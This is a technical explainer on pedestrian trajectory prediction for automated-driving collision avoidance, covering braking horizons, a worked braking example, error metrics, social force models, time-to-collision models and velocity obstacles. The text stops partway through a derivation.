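# Pedestrian trajectory prediction for collision avoidance in automated driving: from social force models to learned predictors

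## Why a car must predict where a pedestrian will walk

Pedestrian trajectory prediction estimates a person's future positions, at fixed time steps, from past sensor observations. Automated cars and driver-assistance systems use it to decide when to slow down for someone who may step into the road. Pedestrians account for 23% of the world's 1.19 million road deaths a year, according to Vinkestijn and You's *GLANCE-LT* (2026), a study of crossing prediction.

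*Prediction Horizon Requirements for Automated Driving* (Muñoz Sánchez, van der Ploeg et al., 2024) cites crash studies in which the most common type of pedestrian collision, 22.8% of the total, involves a person crossing from the right with nothing blocking the line of sight. The cars in those crashes were travelling at 26 to 48 km/h. At city speeds, a car may have to start braking while the person is still on the pavement, so even if it detects them early, it must also predict whether they will step into the road.

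### The chain from sensor to brake

Most automated cars work through a chain of steps. A detector finds objects in the data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and labels each one as a pedestrian, a vehicle or something else. A tracker links the detections of each person from frame to frame and estimates the person's speed. A predictor extends the track into the future. The planner, which chooses the car's speed and path, rules out any path that would hit a person at their predicted position, and the controls then steer, accelerate or brake. *Agent Behaviour Prediction for Urban Autonomous Driving* (Zabolotnii, 2026) tests predictors inside such a chain, using recordings from a Lexus that drives in Tartu, Estonia. The modules share the same onboard computers, so a predictor has to be fast as well as accurate.

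A car must predict what other road users will do, but prediction need not be a separate step in its software. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, built its system from separate modules for years. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single network component that both predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates the car's trajectory.

The simplest input to a predictor is a list of a pedestrian's past x and y coordinates, one pair per time step. These cover an observation window of typically 1 to 5 seconds. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) lists two other kinds of input: raw sensor data, such as camera images, and detailed maps that show lanes and crossings. The output may be a single path, a probability distribution over positions, or several paths with a probability for each.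 Some predictors instead divide the road into a grid and give the probability that someone will occupy each cell.

Small errors in a pedestrian's measured position can cause large errors in the calculated speed. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* (Avineri, Gil and Aperstein, 2026) uses drone recordings from Aachen, Germany, which are accurate to about 10 cm. The recordings have 25 frames a second, so a 10 cm error in one of two successive frames changes the apparent speed by 2.5 m/s, which is faster than a normal walk. Between positions one second apart, the same error changes the speed by only 0.1 m/s. A car's own sensors have further problems that a drone mostly avoids, such as parked vehicles that hide people from view, and the predictor receives no data about a person whom the detector misses.

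### Braking at the last moment and planning ahead

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a driver-assistance system that brakes without the driver when it judges a collision imminent. In *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving*, a study from the car supplier Bosch, Herman, Wagner and colleagues (2020) put the prediction horizon of pedestrian AEB, or how far into the future it predicts, at 1 to 2 seconds. The horizon is deliberately short. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) points out that the earlier a system brakes, the more likely it is that the situation would have changed without any braking. Some early systems were even more cautious. Kooij, Schneider and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Context-based Pedestrian Path Prediction* that, to avoid false activations, the active pedestrian systems then on the market relied mostly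 on a person's current position.

Because an automated car drives the whole journey, it cannot treat every pedestrian as an emergency. Herman and colleagues studied how drivers handle ordinary encounters by measuring 2,238 crossings in front of an approaching car in southern Germany. They recorded the smallest time gap between car and pedestrian while the person crossed the car's 3 m wide corridor. The median was 2.84 seconds, and about a quarter of the gaps were shorter than 2.1 seconds. To keep a 3-second gap, a car has to predict at least 3 seconds ahead, and further if it is to slow down gently.

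Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues simulated a planner that received perfect predictions of a crossing pedestrian, with horizons from 0 to 20 seconds. To avoid every collision, the planner needed 0.8 seconds of prediction at 30 km/h, 1.2 at 40 km/h and 1.6 at 50 km/h. Travel time was best with 7 to 8 seconds, and comfort kept improving up to 15. The long horizon for comfort is consistent with the study's comfortable braking limit of 0.89 m/s², at which a full stop from 50 km/h takes more than 15 seconds and over 100 metres. Real predictions become less accurate further into the future, which the simulation left out, so the results show which horizons would be useful but not whether a real predictor can provide them.

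One vehicle may use both approaches. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a test vehicle whose main software plans ahead using the full set of sensors, while a small separate computer with its own lidar monitors the planned path and can apply the brakes. If an object appears suddenly, this second computer can brake based on the object's position alone, before its speed can be estimated reliably.

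### A worked example

A car travels at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and is 35 m from the point where a pedestrian would cross its path. The pedestrian is 2 m from the kerb and walks straight towards the road at 1.34 m/s, the average walking speed that Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues use. The car's path begins 1 m beyond the kerb. The car needs 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². This is hard braking. *VLM-VPI* (2026), a simulation study of cars meeting pedestrians, puts 0.7 g (6.9 m/s²) near the limit on a dry road and treats 1.0 g as a theoretical maximum.

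To stop, the car needs the distance it covers while reacting plus its braking distance, v·t + v²/(2a). With these numbers that is 6.9 m + 12.1 m, or about 19 m. That leaves 16 m to spare, which the car covers in 1.15 s.

| Time from now | Car's distance to the crossing point | Pedestrian | If the car decides to brake at this moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 35 m | 2 m short of the kerb | It stops with 16 m to spare |
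| 1.15 s | 19 m | 0.46 m short of the kerb | It only just stops in time |
| 1.49 s | 14.3 m | At the kerb | It hits the pedestrian at about 31 km/h |
| 2.24 s | 3.9 m | Enters the car's path | It hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h, before the brakes act |
| 2.52 s | 0 m | 0.38 m inside the car's path | Too late |

Brake engineers use the term "time-to-brake threshold" for the last moment at which braking can still avoid a crash. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) treats anything that delays braking past this threshold as the likely cause of a crash. In the example, the threshold falls at 1.15 s, when the pedestrian is still almost half a metre from the kerb and could still stop there. A system that waits until the pedestrian steps onto the road is a third of a second too late. With gentler braking at 0.7 g, the system must decide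 by about 1.0 s.

When the car decides whether to brake, the collision is 1.37 s away, so the predictor must be right about where the pedestrian will be 1.37 s later. Vinkestijn and You ask for predictions two to four seconds ahead, because a surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 s to stop from speeds of 30 to 70 km/h. That time includes the driver's reaction and the whole duration of braking. But a braking car takes longer to reach the collision point than one that keeps its speed, so in the example the car can begin its 2.24 s stop 1.37 s before the collision would happen. Two to four seconds is a sensible target for warning a driver or slowing smoothly, but an automated emergency stop at this speed needs less.

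In road-vehicle tests, Tolksdorf (2026) found that evasive steering could avoid collisions that emergency braking could not. The system tested accounts for uncertainty in pedestrian predictions before it chooses a manoeuvre. The example considers only braking, which is simpler to calculate.

### Why pedestrians are harder to predict than cars

A car travelling at 50 km/h will be roughly straight ahead of its current position a second later, because its inertia rules out most other positions. A pedestrian has little inertia and can change speed and direction unexpectedly (Zhang and Berger, 2023, *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction Using Deep Learning Methods for Urban Scenarios*). In the example, the pedestrian can still stop at the kerb after the car's last chance to brake. Stopping within the remaining 0.46 m takes a deceleration of about 2 m/s², a quarter of the car's braking deceleration.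 Even a perfect measurement at 1.15 s would not show whether the pedestrian will stop, because they may not have decided yet.

A car also cannot directly observe a pedestrian's goal. Vinkestijn and You compared people who crossed with people who did not in PIE, a set of dashcam recordings from Toronto. Four seconds before the event, 38% of those who went on to cross were moving towards the road, against 30% of those who stayed. The two groups' movement differed clearly only in the last two seconds. Abdel Madjid and colleagues note that people also stop to check a phone, turn to greet someone, or hesitate halfway across.

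Small errors in a pedestrian's predicted position or speed can change whether a car predicts a collision. Kooij and colleagues observed that an error of 30 cm in sideways position can place the person just inside or just outside the car's path. In the example, the pedestrian is 0.38 m inside the path when the car arrives, so an error of 30 cm leaves a margin of 8 cm. If the pedestrian walks at less than 1.19 m/s instead of 1.34 m/s, the front of the car arrives before the pedestrian enters its path. That difference of 0.15 m/s is less than half the standard deviation of walking speed between people, which was 0.37 m/s in the data that Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues used. A predictor therefore has to measure each pedestrian's speed instead of assuming the average.

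### The terms and the scores

The simplest predictor, the constant-velocity model, assumes that the pedestrian keeps their latest speed and direction. In the example, it predicts that the pedestrian will be 0.68 m beyond the kerb after 2 s. More complex predictors are worth using only if they outperform this model, and they do not always do so.

Time to collision (TTC), which Hayward introduced in 1972, is the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present velocity. In the example it is 2.5 s. TTC is undefined when the two are not on a collision course, as in the track experiments of *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025). If the pedestrian in the example walked at only 1.0 m/s, the car would pass before the person reached its path, so TTC would be undefined. Herman and colleagues, among others, use the simpler formula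 d/v, the car's distance divided by its speed. This still gives 2.5 s for the slower pedestrian, so two systems with the same TTC limit can behave differently if they define TTC differently.

Researchers score a predicted path by its distance from the path the person took. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance over the whole horizon, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the end. Suppose the constant-velocity model predicts a pedestrian's position every half second up to 2.5 s, and the pedestrian stops abruptly at the kerb. The first three predictions are right to within a centimetre, but the last two are wrong by 0.68 m and 1.35 m. The ADE is then 0.41 m and the FDE 1.35 m. Although an ADE of 0.41 m looks harmless, the model placed the pedestrian in front of the car when they were standing on the pavement.

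The best predictor of Avineri and colleagues reached an ADE of 0.18 m and an FDE of 0.49 m at one intersection, with a horizon of 2.4 s. Its typical error at the end of the horizon is therefore larger than the 0.38 m that decides the outcome in the example, although error parallel to the kerb is less dangerous. Avineri and colleagues also counted how often errors exceeded 1 m, reasoning that a few large misses can matter more for safety than the average.

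A multimodal prediction includes several distinct futures, here that the pedestrian crosses and that the pedestrian stops at the kerb. Zhang and Berger warn that a model limited to one prediction can learn an "average behavior" that nobody would show. In the example, after 2.5 s the crossing pedestrian is 0.35 m inside the car's path and the stopping pedestrian is at the kerb. The point halfway between them is 0.32 m outside the path, so a car relying on the average would not brake.

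Best-of-K error evaluates a multimodal predictor on K predicted paths, counting only the one closest to the path the pedestrian took. A predictor that outputs both "cross" and "stop at the kerb" gets an error near zero whichever the pedestrian does, even if it gives the car no indication of which to expect. Raising K also lowers the error without any improvement in the predictor. In Zabolotnii's tests, a neural network named GATraj had a best-of-K average error of 1.72 m with one path, 0.98 m with five and 0.83 m with ten. A large K also made planning harder, because the planner has to account for every path it receives.

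Predictors differ mainly in how they model human movement. Social force models borrow from physics and treat pedestrians as particles attracted to goals and repelled by other people. Related models use the time to collision, or the set of velocities that would avoid one. Kalman filters estimate position and speed from noisy measurements and extrapolate from them, and some versions switch between walking and stopping modes. Gaussian processes assign probabilities to whole paths, for one pedestrian or for a crowd. Neural networks learn from recordings how pedestrians react to each other, and later designs predict several possible paths for the same person. Other predictors estimate whether a person intends to cross from their pose and gaze, without predicting a path.

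## Social forces: pedestrians as particles

The social force model treats a pedestrian as a particle and computes its acceleration as the sum of terms such as a pull towards a goal and a push away from other people. Helbing and Molnár (1995), in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, built it on the psychologist Kurt Lewin's idea that "social forces" guide changes in behaviour. These forces represent the pedestrian's own motivation to speed up, slow down or turn, not physical forces on the body. Helbing and Molnár argued that simple equations can describe walking because people have met the same situations so often that they mostly react automatically.

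To run the model, a programmer specifies each person's position, velocity, desired speed and goal, along with the positions of walls. The computer sums the forces on each person, calculates where everyone will be a fraction of a second later, and repeats. The output is one path per person over any prediction horizon.

### The terms and their values

The first term pulls people back to the velocity they want:

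(v₀·e − v) / τ

Here v is the current velocity, v₀ the desired speed, e the direction of the goal and τ the relaxation time. Helbing and Molnár set τ to 0.5 s and drew the desired speeds from a normal distribution with a mean of 1.34 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.26 m/s. A person starting from rest with nobody nearby reaches 63% of the desired speed after 0.5 s and 98% after 2 s. With a smaller τ, simulated people walk more aggressively because they return to their own course sooner.

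The second term keeps people apart and weakens exponentially with distance. For a stationary neighbour, the repulsion is (2.1/0.3)·exp(−r/0.3) m/s², where r is the distance in metres. Walls and other borders repel more strongly but over a shorter range, at (10/0.2)·exp(−r/0.2) m/s². For comparison, the pull towards the goal is 2.7 m/s² for an average walker who has stopped.

| Distance | Repulsion from a standing neighbour | Repulsion from a border |
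|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1.3 m/s² | 4.1 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0.25 m/s² | 0.34 m/s² |
| 2 m | 0.009 m/s² | 0.002 m/s² |

A walking neighbour needs room for the next steps, so the lines of equal repulsion around them are ellipses that stretch out ahead. In the formula, b takes the place of the distance r:

2b = √((|r| + |r − s|)² − |s|²)

Here r is the vector from the neighbour to the pedestrian, and s is the distance the neighbour will cover in the next 2 s, about 2.7 m at normal walking speed. The ellipse makes the repulsion depend strongly on the neighbour's motion. If a pedestrian stands 2 m in front of a neighbour and 10 cm to one side, the repulsion is 0.009 m/s² when the neighbour stands still and about 5.5 m/s² when the neighbour walks towards them at 1.34 m/s. Almost all of the larger repulsion is sideways, so the pedestrian steps out of the way.

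An attraction term draws people towards friends, street performers or shop windows, and weakens as their interest fades. A weight halves the effect of anything outside a 200° field of view centred on the walking direction. The model also caps each person's speed at 1.3 times their desired speed.

### Lanes, doors and the random term

Helbing and Molnár used the model to simulate people walking in both directions along a walkway 10 m wide and 50 m long, and the two streams formed four lanes. At a density of 0.3 people per square metre, the number of lanes grew in proportion to the walkway's width, by about one for every 2.8 m. In a second simulation, two groups tried to pass through a narrow door from opposite sides. Once one person got through, others from the same group could follow easily, until pressure from the waiting group stopped the stream and reversed it.

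Both patterns occur in real crowds, and no rule in the program prescribes them. Helbing and Molnár pointed out in a follow-up, *Self-Organization Phenomena in Pedestrian Crowds*, that lanes form even though the model has no preference for the left or right side. A person who walks behind others going the same way has to dodge less often. The simulations also produced temporary roundabouts where streams cross, which the researchers only afterwards found in real crowds. This is good evidence that repulsion plus a goal explains how crowds organise themselves at moderate densities, though a model can produce realistic lanes even if it places each person wrongly.

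The social force model's equations include a random term for accidental deviations and for ambiguous situations, such as an obstacle that a person could pass equally well on either side. Helbing and Molnár left this term out of their 1995 simulations for simplicity, so only the desired speeds and the places where people entered were random. People often call the model deterministic, which is true of those simulations but not of the equations.

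The random term can change the outcome of a simulation. *Pedestrian, Crowd, and Evacuation Dynamics* (Helbing and Johansson, 2013) describes simulations of pedestrians walking in both directions along a corridor. At high density, stronger random movements destroyed the lanes, and the corridor then jammed. Real crowds rarely stay jammed like this, because people turn their shoulders and squeeze past.

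A predictor could run the model many times with different random values to obtain a distribution of paths. This distribution would represent small variations in walking well, but not the choice between crossing and stopping at the kerb, because that choice depends on the pedestrian's goal, which is an input to the model.

### Adding the car

The 1995 model has no term for vehicles. In the earlier example of a car at 50 km/h, 35 m from the crossing point, a pedestrian standing in the car's place would exert a repulsion of about 10⁻⁵⁰ m/s². Treating the car as an extremely fast pedestrian extends its ellipse 28 m ahead, but the force is still too weak to change the pedestrian's step. At 1.15 s, the last moment at which the car can brake in time, the car is 19 m from the crossing point, the pedestrian is 1.46 m from its path, and the force is 0.04 m/s².

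Later researchers therefore added a separate force for cars. The review *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Pedestrian-Vehicle Mixed Environments* (2023) describes models that use a different formula for vehicles than for pedestrians, or the same formula with different parameter values. It also describes models that represent the car as an ellipse, so that the pedestrian's distance from it depends on which way the car is facing.

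Yang, Johora and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-Goal Social Force Model for Collective Pedestrian Motion Under Vehicle Influence*, designed a vehicle force that depends on the car's speed and pushes people sideways, away from the car's path. The force has full strength alongside the car and over the distance the car will travel in the next 2 s, then fades to zero over another half metre. It halves with every 0.2 m of sideways distance. Their simulated pedestrians also look 3 to 4 m ahead in a fan of directions and move in the free direction closest to their goal.

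In the example, the zone extending 2 s ahead of the car reaches the crossing point after about 0.5 s, when the pedestrian is 2.3 m from the car's path. The push is still negligible then, and reaches only about 0.5% of its peak by 1.15 s. But the zone blocks the direct route, so the simulated pedestrian turns aside more than half a second before the car has to decide. A real pedestrian who has not noticed the car would keep walking, and a car that relied on this prediction would not brake for them.

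Yang and colleagues fitted their model to three sets of recordings and compared it with two simpler models. The first moves the pedestrian straight to the goal at the desired speed. The second is an ordinary social force model that treats the car as a static obstacle. The table gives the average error, scaled to a 5-second horizon, and the share of the simulated path that overlaps the car.

| Recordings | Straight line | Car as static obstacle | Yang and colleagues' model |
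|---|---|---|---|
| Shared street in Hamburg | 0.90 m, 2.3% | 0.90 m, 0.9% | 0.78 m, 0.2% |
| Controlled experiments in Ohio | 0.38 m, 2.0% | 0.46 m, 0.3% | 0.39 m, 0.1% |
| University campus in Dalian | 0.31 m, 2.6% | 0.54 m, 0.9% | 0.59 m, 0.5% |

The straight-line prediction was more accurate on two of the three sets. Yang and colleagues still excluded it from their comparison because its pedestrians walk through cars, which they considered unacceptable. That is reasonable for a simulation, but a braking system should treat a predicted path that runs into the car as a warning and act on it.

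The fitted values should also be used with caution. The 2-second reach and half-metre fade were identical on all three datasets, which suggests that the limits of the search, rather than the data, determined them. The recordings come from shared streets, a campus and staged encounters, so applying the values at 50 km/h is an extrapolation.

*A Multi-State Social Force Based Framework for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2020) adds a rule that determines whether a pedestrian crosses, so the forces affect only how the pedestrian walks. The simulated pedestrian waits beside the road until the time gap to the car exceeds a limit, then starts to cross. While the pedestrian is in the lane, the model compares the time the car needs to arrive (its distance divided by its speed) with the time the pedestrian needs to reach the far side. The vehicle force disappears once the pedestrian has left the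 lane.

### Fitting the forces to video

Helbing and Molnár chose parameter values compatible with measurements but did not fit them to recorded paths. Johansson, Helbing and Shukla (2008), in *Specification of a Microscopic Pedestrian Model by Evolutionary Adjustment*, fitted the parameters to overhead video from Budapest and Stuttgart of people near escalators, people in a shopping mall and students in a crossing experiment. They tracked each head, replaced one person at a time with a simulated one and ran the model for 1.5 s while everybody else followed their recorded path. An evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best parameter sets and varies them at random, searched for the values with the smallest error.

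Johansson and colleagues expressed the error as a share of the distance the person walked. It was 0.66 with no social forces and 0.59 with the 1995 elliptical form of the repulsion. A newer form, in which the repulsion depends on the two people's relative velocity, reduced it to 0.39. For someone who walks 2 m in 1.5 s, the error is still about 0.8 m, even though they averaged only the middle 30% of the errors to exclude unusual behaviour. They attributed most of the remaining error to differences between people.

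The fit also made the repulsion weaker at short distances and stronger at long ones. When the repulsion depends only on distance, the best strength was 0.42 m/s² with a range of 1.65 m, compared with 7 m/s² and 0.3 m for a standing neighbour in 1995. The fitted force is about a quarter of the old one at 0.5 m and 14 times as strong at 2 m. These values are poorly determined, because many combinations of strength and range fit each video almost equally well, and the uncertainties were about 60% of the values. The result for the field of view was clearer, with people reacting almost only to what was in front of them, within about 180°.

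### Overlaps, oscillations and sums in dense crowds

The 1995 lanes formed with more than 3 m² per person. In denser crowds, simulated people may overlap or rock back and forth. Chraibi, Seyfried and Schadschneider (2010), in *Generalized Centrifugal Force Model for Pedestrian Dynamics*, studied both problems in a related force model, with 35 people leaving a 4 m by 4 m room through one door. Repulsion strong enough to prevent overlaps made people step backwards, while weaker repulsion stopped the backward steps but let bodies overlap. No setting removed both problems, although a careful choice made the overlaps negligible.

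The oscillation arises because, close to a resting position, someone walking towards a standing person behaves like a weight on a spring, with the repulsion acting as the spring and the relaxation term as the damping. Chraibi (2014), in *Oscillating behavior within the social force model*, showed that movement along a line is free of oscillation only if a·τ²/b is below 1/4, where a is the strength of the repulsion, b its range and τ the relaxation time. For values from a laboratory experiment (a = 4.5 m/s², b = 1.25 m and τ = 0.54 s), the expression is about 1, four times the limit. Chraibi concluded that reasonable values inevitably cause oscillations unless the force also depends on velocity.

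Kretz (2015), in *On Oscillations in the Social Force Model*, disagreed and derived exact conditions under which oscillations do not occur. The desired speed must satisfy 4·v₀·τ ≤ b, and the repulsion must be strong enough to stop the pedestrian before contact. Where the pedestrian comes to rest, the repulsion equals v₀/τ, and substituting this value into Chraibi's condition gives Kretz's.

Kretz is right that some values satisfy the condition, but they are unrealistic for the original force. With the 1995 values, the condition allows only desired speeds up to 0.15 m/s, about a ninth of normal walking speed. An average walker would come to rest with their centre 0.29 m from the other person's, which is too close for two bodies to fit. Kretz also found that the two complete sets of measured or published values violate the condition, and took this to suggest that few values give realistic results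 when the force depends on distance alone.

Part of the difficulty is that τ sets both how quickly people reach their desired speed and how far a steady push deflects them, since a push f changes the walking velocity by τ·f. The paper on the crowd simulator *Vadere* (2019) criticises all force-based models for giving the relaxation time several roles.

Numerical errors add to these problems. The field-of-view weight jumps from 1 to 0.5 at the edge of the visible angle, and the pull toward a goal reverses when someone steps past it. A simulation with fixed time steps loses accuracy at such jumps. *Basics of Modelling the Pedestrian Flow* used steps of 0.001 s for a version with smooth forces. Lakoba, Kaup and Finkelstein (2005), in *Modifications of the Helbing-Molnár-Farkas-Vicsek Social Force Model for Pedestrian Evolution*, developed a calculation scheme that prevents overlaps and made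 more realistic parameter values possible, but this required extra features and parameters.

Adding up the forces from several pedestrians is a problem. Steffen and Seyfried (2008), in *The Repulsive Force in Continuous Space Models of Pedestrian Movement*, derived the force from measurements of how walking speed in single file depends on the distance to the person in front. If the forces from everyone ahead added up, the repulsion from each person would have to weaken at close range and become attraction below 0.45 m. They concluded that in single file normally only the nearest person matters.

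Summing forces also describes steering poorly. A pedestrian who meets another head-on has to turn clearly left or right, but the summed forces mostly slow them down. If people stand on both sides, the sideways forces cancel and the total may point backwards, even when there is a gap straight ahead. Steffen and Seyfried suggested instead that pedestrians take the free path that needs the least steering.

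In the densest crowds, people no longer control their own movement, so the idea of a social force no longer makes sense. Helbing and Johansson therefore add physical contact forces, which resist the compression of bodies and account for friction between them. They describe how, in the crowd disaster near Mecca on 12 January 2006, pilgrims moved smoothly for hours before stop-and-go waves began at 11:53, and by about 12:19 the crowd was pushing people in random directions. Average densities rarely exceed 6 people per square metre, but local densities can be almost twice that. To reproduce the stop-and-go waves, Helbing and Johansson used a different model, in which people move forward and gaps move backward through the crowd.

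### Predicting one person instead of a crowd

A car is usually near only a few pedestrians at low density, so most of these crowd problems matter little for automated driving. The difficulty is that the model's inputs are unknown. In the example, the pedestrian already walks at the desired speed, nobody else is nearby and the car is too far away to exert a force. Every term in the 1995 model is therefore zero, and it gives the same prediction as the constant-velocity model, that the pedestrian walks into the road.

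Helbing and Molnár also count street edges among the borders that people keep away from. If a programmer includes the kerb as a border, the simulated pedestrian rocks back and forth and settles about 0.6 m short of it. The model therefore predicts a crossing or a stop depending on whether the programmer included the kerb, and the forces don't determine which prediction is correct. An automated car with about two seconds to act mainly needs to know whether the pedestrian will cross or stop.

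Studies that fit the model avoid this difficulty by using data from later in the recording. Johansson and colleagues used the end of each person's recorded path as the goal and the highest speed along it as the desired speed. Yang and colleagues extended the recorded path to get a goal and averaged the walking speed over the whole recording. Both moved the other people along their recorded paths during the test. A car has none of this information, so its prediction errors would be larger than the published ones.

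People also differ in how they walk. When Yang and colleagues divided pedestrians into three groups with separate parameter values, the error on the Hamburg recordings fell from 0.85 m to 0.78 m. They assigned people to groups by fitting the model to each complete path, which a car cannot do for a pedestrian it has tracked for only a second.

Social force models amplify measurement errors. With a repulsion range of 0.3 m, a 10 cm error in the distance between two people changes the force between them by about 40%. With the 0.08 m range common in evacuation models, the same error changes it by a factor of 3.5. The wrong force moves the simulated person to a wrong position, which changes the forces on their neighbours at the next step, so one badly measured person in a group on a crossing can disturb the predictions for everyone nearby.

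The social force model was meant to simulate crowds rather than forecast individuals. Helbing and Johansson write that a reliable crowd simulation requires only the percentage of people who turn right at the next corner, not whether a certain pedestrian does. Their method relies on individual differences averaging out, but a car has to avoid each individual pedestrian.

### What the model still offers

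Engineers can interpret the social force model because each term has a plain meaning and the parameters are distances, times and accelerations that they can compare with measurements. If a predicted path bends, they can find out which term caused the bend. The model also needs little data. Johansson and colleagues used three videos, and Yang and colleagues fitted seven parameters to sets of 199 to 584 recorded paths. Some neural networks now include force terms for the same reasons.

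A vehicle force also makes the prediction depend on what the car does. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) builds a social force model of a single pedestrian into a car's decision-making, with one term for the pedestrian's goal and one for the vehicle. A planner can then compare how the pedestrian would react if the car slowed down or kept going. This could help with the freezing robot problem, but it is safe only if the planner also allows for a pedestrian who does not react.

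The model's strongest use in automated driving is to create test scenes, because the test designer chooses the goals and parameters that are unknown when predicting real pedestrians. Yang and colleagues propose simulated pedestrians for rare or hostile situations that are hard to observe on real roads. The robot simulator IR-SIM includes the model with default values such as a relaxation time of 0.5 s, the same as in 1995. Some simulated pedestrians should be careless, since a test in which everyone avoids the car cannot show whether the car can brake in time. Setting the vehicle force to zero produces a pedestrian who walks into the road without reacting to the car.

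## Predicting from time to collision and safe velocities

Two people walking towards each other usually step aside several metres before they meet. Helbing and Molnár approximated this by stretching the repulsion ahead of a moving neighbour. Other hand-written models first compute where both people will be if neither changes course, then make the pedestrian react to those future positions.

The same example can show how each model works. Two people walk towards each other at 1.3 m/s each. They are 5.2 m apart along the walking direction, and their paths are 0.3 m apart. Each body is a disc with a radius of 0.25 m, so the discs touch when their centres are 0.5 m apart. If neither person reacts, their centres will be 0.3 m apart after 2 s. The discs will first touch after 1.85 s, which is the time to collision.

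### Linear Trajectory Avoidance

Pellegrini, Ess and colleagues (2009), in *You'll Never Walk Alone*, introduced Linear Trajectory Avoidance, in which a pedestrian extends everyone's current velocity in a straight line and looks for the point of closest approach. Let k be the pedestrian's position relative to another person and q the relative velocity. After t seconds the distance between them is |k + t·q|, which is smallest at

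t* = −(k·q) / |q|²

In the example t* is 2 s and the distance d at that moment is 0.3 m. The pedestrian then chooses the velocity v with the lowest "energy", which here means a cost:

E(v) = Σ w·exp(−d²/2σ²) + λ₁·(u − |v|)² − λ₂·cos θ

The first term sums the penalties for passing close to other people. The second penalises departures from the desired speed u, and the third rewards walking towards the goal, where θ is the angle between v and the goal's direction. The weight w is larger for people who are near and ahead. At each time step, the simulated pedestrian moves with a blend of the old velocity and the best new one.

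Suppose σ is 0.36 m. Keeping course gives a first term of 0.71 before weighting. If one person adds a sideways speed of 0.2 m/s, the closest approach grows to 0.70 m and the term falls to 0.15. This turns the person by only 9°, so the other two terms hardly change. The model therefore produces an early, slight change of direction, which is what people do.

Pellegrini and colleagues trained the model on their own bird's-eye recordings of busy places in Zürich, then used it to track people from a camera on a vehicle. Tracking improved, especially while people were hidden from view. A motion model matters most then, because the tracker has no detections and must rely on the prediction. Tracking is a weaker test of the model than predicting two seconds ahead for braking.

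The cost depends on how close two people will pass, but not on how soon. The model accounts for urgency only through the weight, which decreases as their current distance grows. A fast car 35 m away would therefore have almost no effect, as in the 1995 social force model.

### A power law in time to collision

Karamouzas, Skinner and Guy (2014), in *Universal power law governing pedestrian interactions*, measured which quantity people respond to. They collected 1,146 outdoor paths, 360 from the Zürich recordings and the rest from a shopping street in Nicosia and a campus in Tel Aviv. They also used 354 paths from laboratory experiments in Jülich, where dense crowds walked through a bottleneck.

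For each separation between two people, they compared how often it occurred with how often it would occur if people ignored each other. They estimated the second number by shuffling the times in the recordings, so that each person was paired with people who had been there at other moments. If g, the ratio of the first number to the second, is well below 1, people avoid that separation. They converted g into an interaction energy, E ∝ ln(1/g), using a step from statistical physics that assumes the crowd's density and speed stay roughly constant.

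When they plotted g against distance, the result depended on how fast the two people were approaching each other. Pairs with similar velocities often walked close together, while pairs that approached quickly kept further apart. When they plotted g against time to collision, the curves for different approach speeds coincided. The energy fell with the square of the time to collision: the fitted exponent was 2.05 ± 0.12 outdoors and 2.02 ± 0.19 in the bottleneck. They summarised this as

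E(τ) = (k/τ²)·exp(−τ/τ₀)

where τ is the time to collision, k a constant and τ₀ a cut-off of about 3 s. Going from 2 s to 1 s raises the energy 5.6 times. Below about 0.2 s the energy stopped rising, probably because people cannot react that fast.

The cut-off is less certain than the exponent. The interaction vanished beyond 2.4 s outdoors and 1.4 s in the bottleneck. Karamouzas and colleagues attributed the difference to neighbours hiding people further away, and took 3 s as the range without such screening. The exponent is also based on a narrow range of times, from 0.4 to 2.4 s outdoors and 0.2 to 1.4 s in the bottleneck.

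This is strong evidence against forces that depend only on distance. Two people who were not on a collision course showed no sign of repulsion once they were more than 0.4 m apart. Karamouzas and colleagues also simulated crowds with a distance-based force, and when they analysed the simulated paths in the same way, the energy did not depend on time to collision. When they used a force derived from the power law instead, the simulated crowds reproduced the law, formed lanes and clogged at doors.

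With the default parameter values, that force slows each person in the example at 0.13 m/s² and pushes them aside at 0.10 m/s². If neither has reacted when 1 s remains before the collision, these accelerations are 0.97 and 0.72 m/s². The force is zero for any pair not on a collision course, so a small error in a measured velocity can switch the reaction on or off.

The law does not hold in every crowd. *Dimensionless Numbers Reveal Distinct Regimes* (Cordes, Schadschneider and Nicolas, 2023) found that time to collision describes behavior in sparse crowds with conflicting paths, whereas distance describes behavior in dense, waiting crowds. In the paper's simulations, people who reacted only to distance bumped into each other where two streams crossed. People who reacted only to time to collision stood still in a waiting room, since nobody was about to collide. A pedestrian at the roadside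 is usually in the sparse case, but Karamouzas and colleagues had no cars in their data.

Traffic studies support the same conclusion, though the effect is small. In *Snapshot*, Uhlemann, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave a neural network the positions of up to seven road users around each pedestrian. Its average error over 6 s was 0.583 m with no neighbours, 0.565 m with the nearest ones and 0.548 m with those that posed the greatest collision risk, which depends on the time and distance of closest approach. Avineri and colleagues added the time to collision with vehicles and the location of crossings to a network's input. Average errors above 1 m became a third less frequent, but final errors above 1 m became only 6% less frequent. The test does not separate the effects of the two additions.

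### Forbidden velocities for two discs

Velocity obstacle methods forbid velocities that would lead to a collision, rather than penalizing them. Robotics researchers developed these methods in the 1990s to steer robots among moving obstacles, and others later used them to simulate and predict how people move.

Take two discs A and B. Let p be the vector from A to B, R the sum of their radii, and w the velocity of A relative to B. After t seconds A has moved t·w relative to B, so the discs overlap if |t·w − p| ≤ R. Dividing by t gives

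|w − p/t| ≤ R/t

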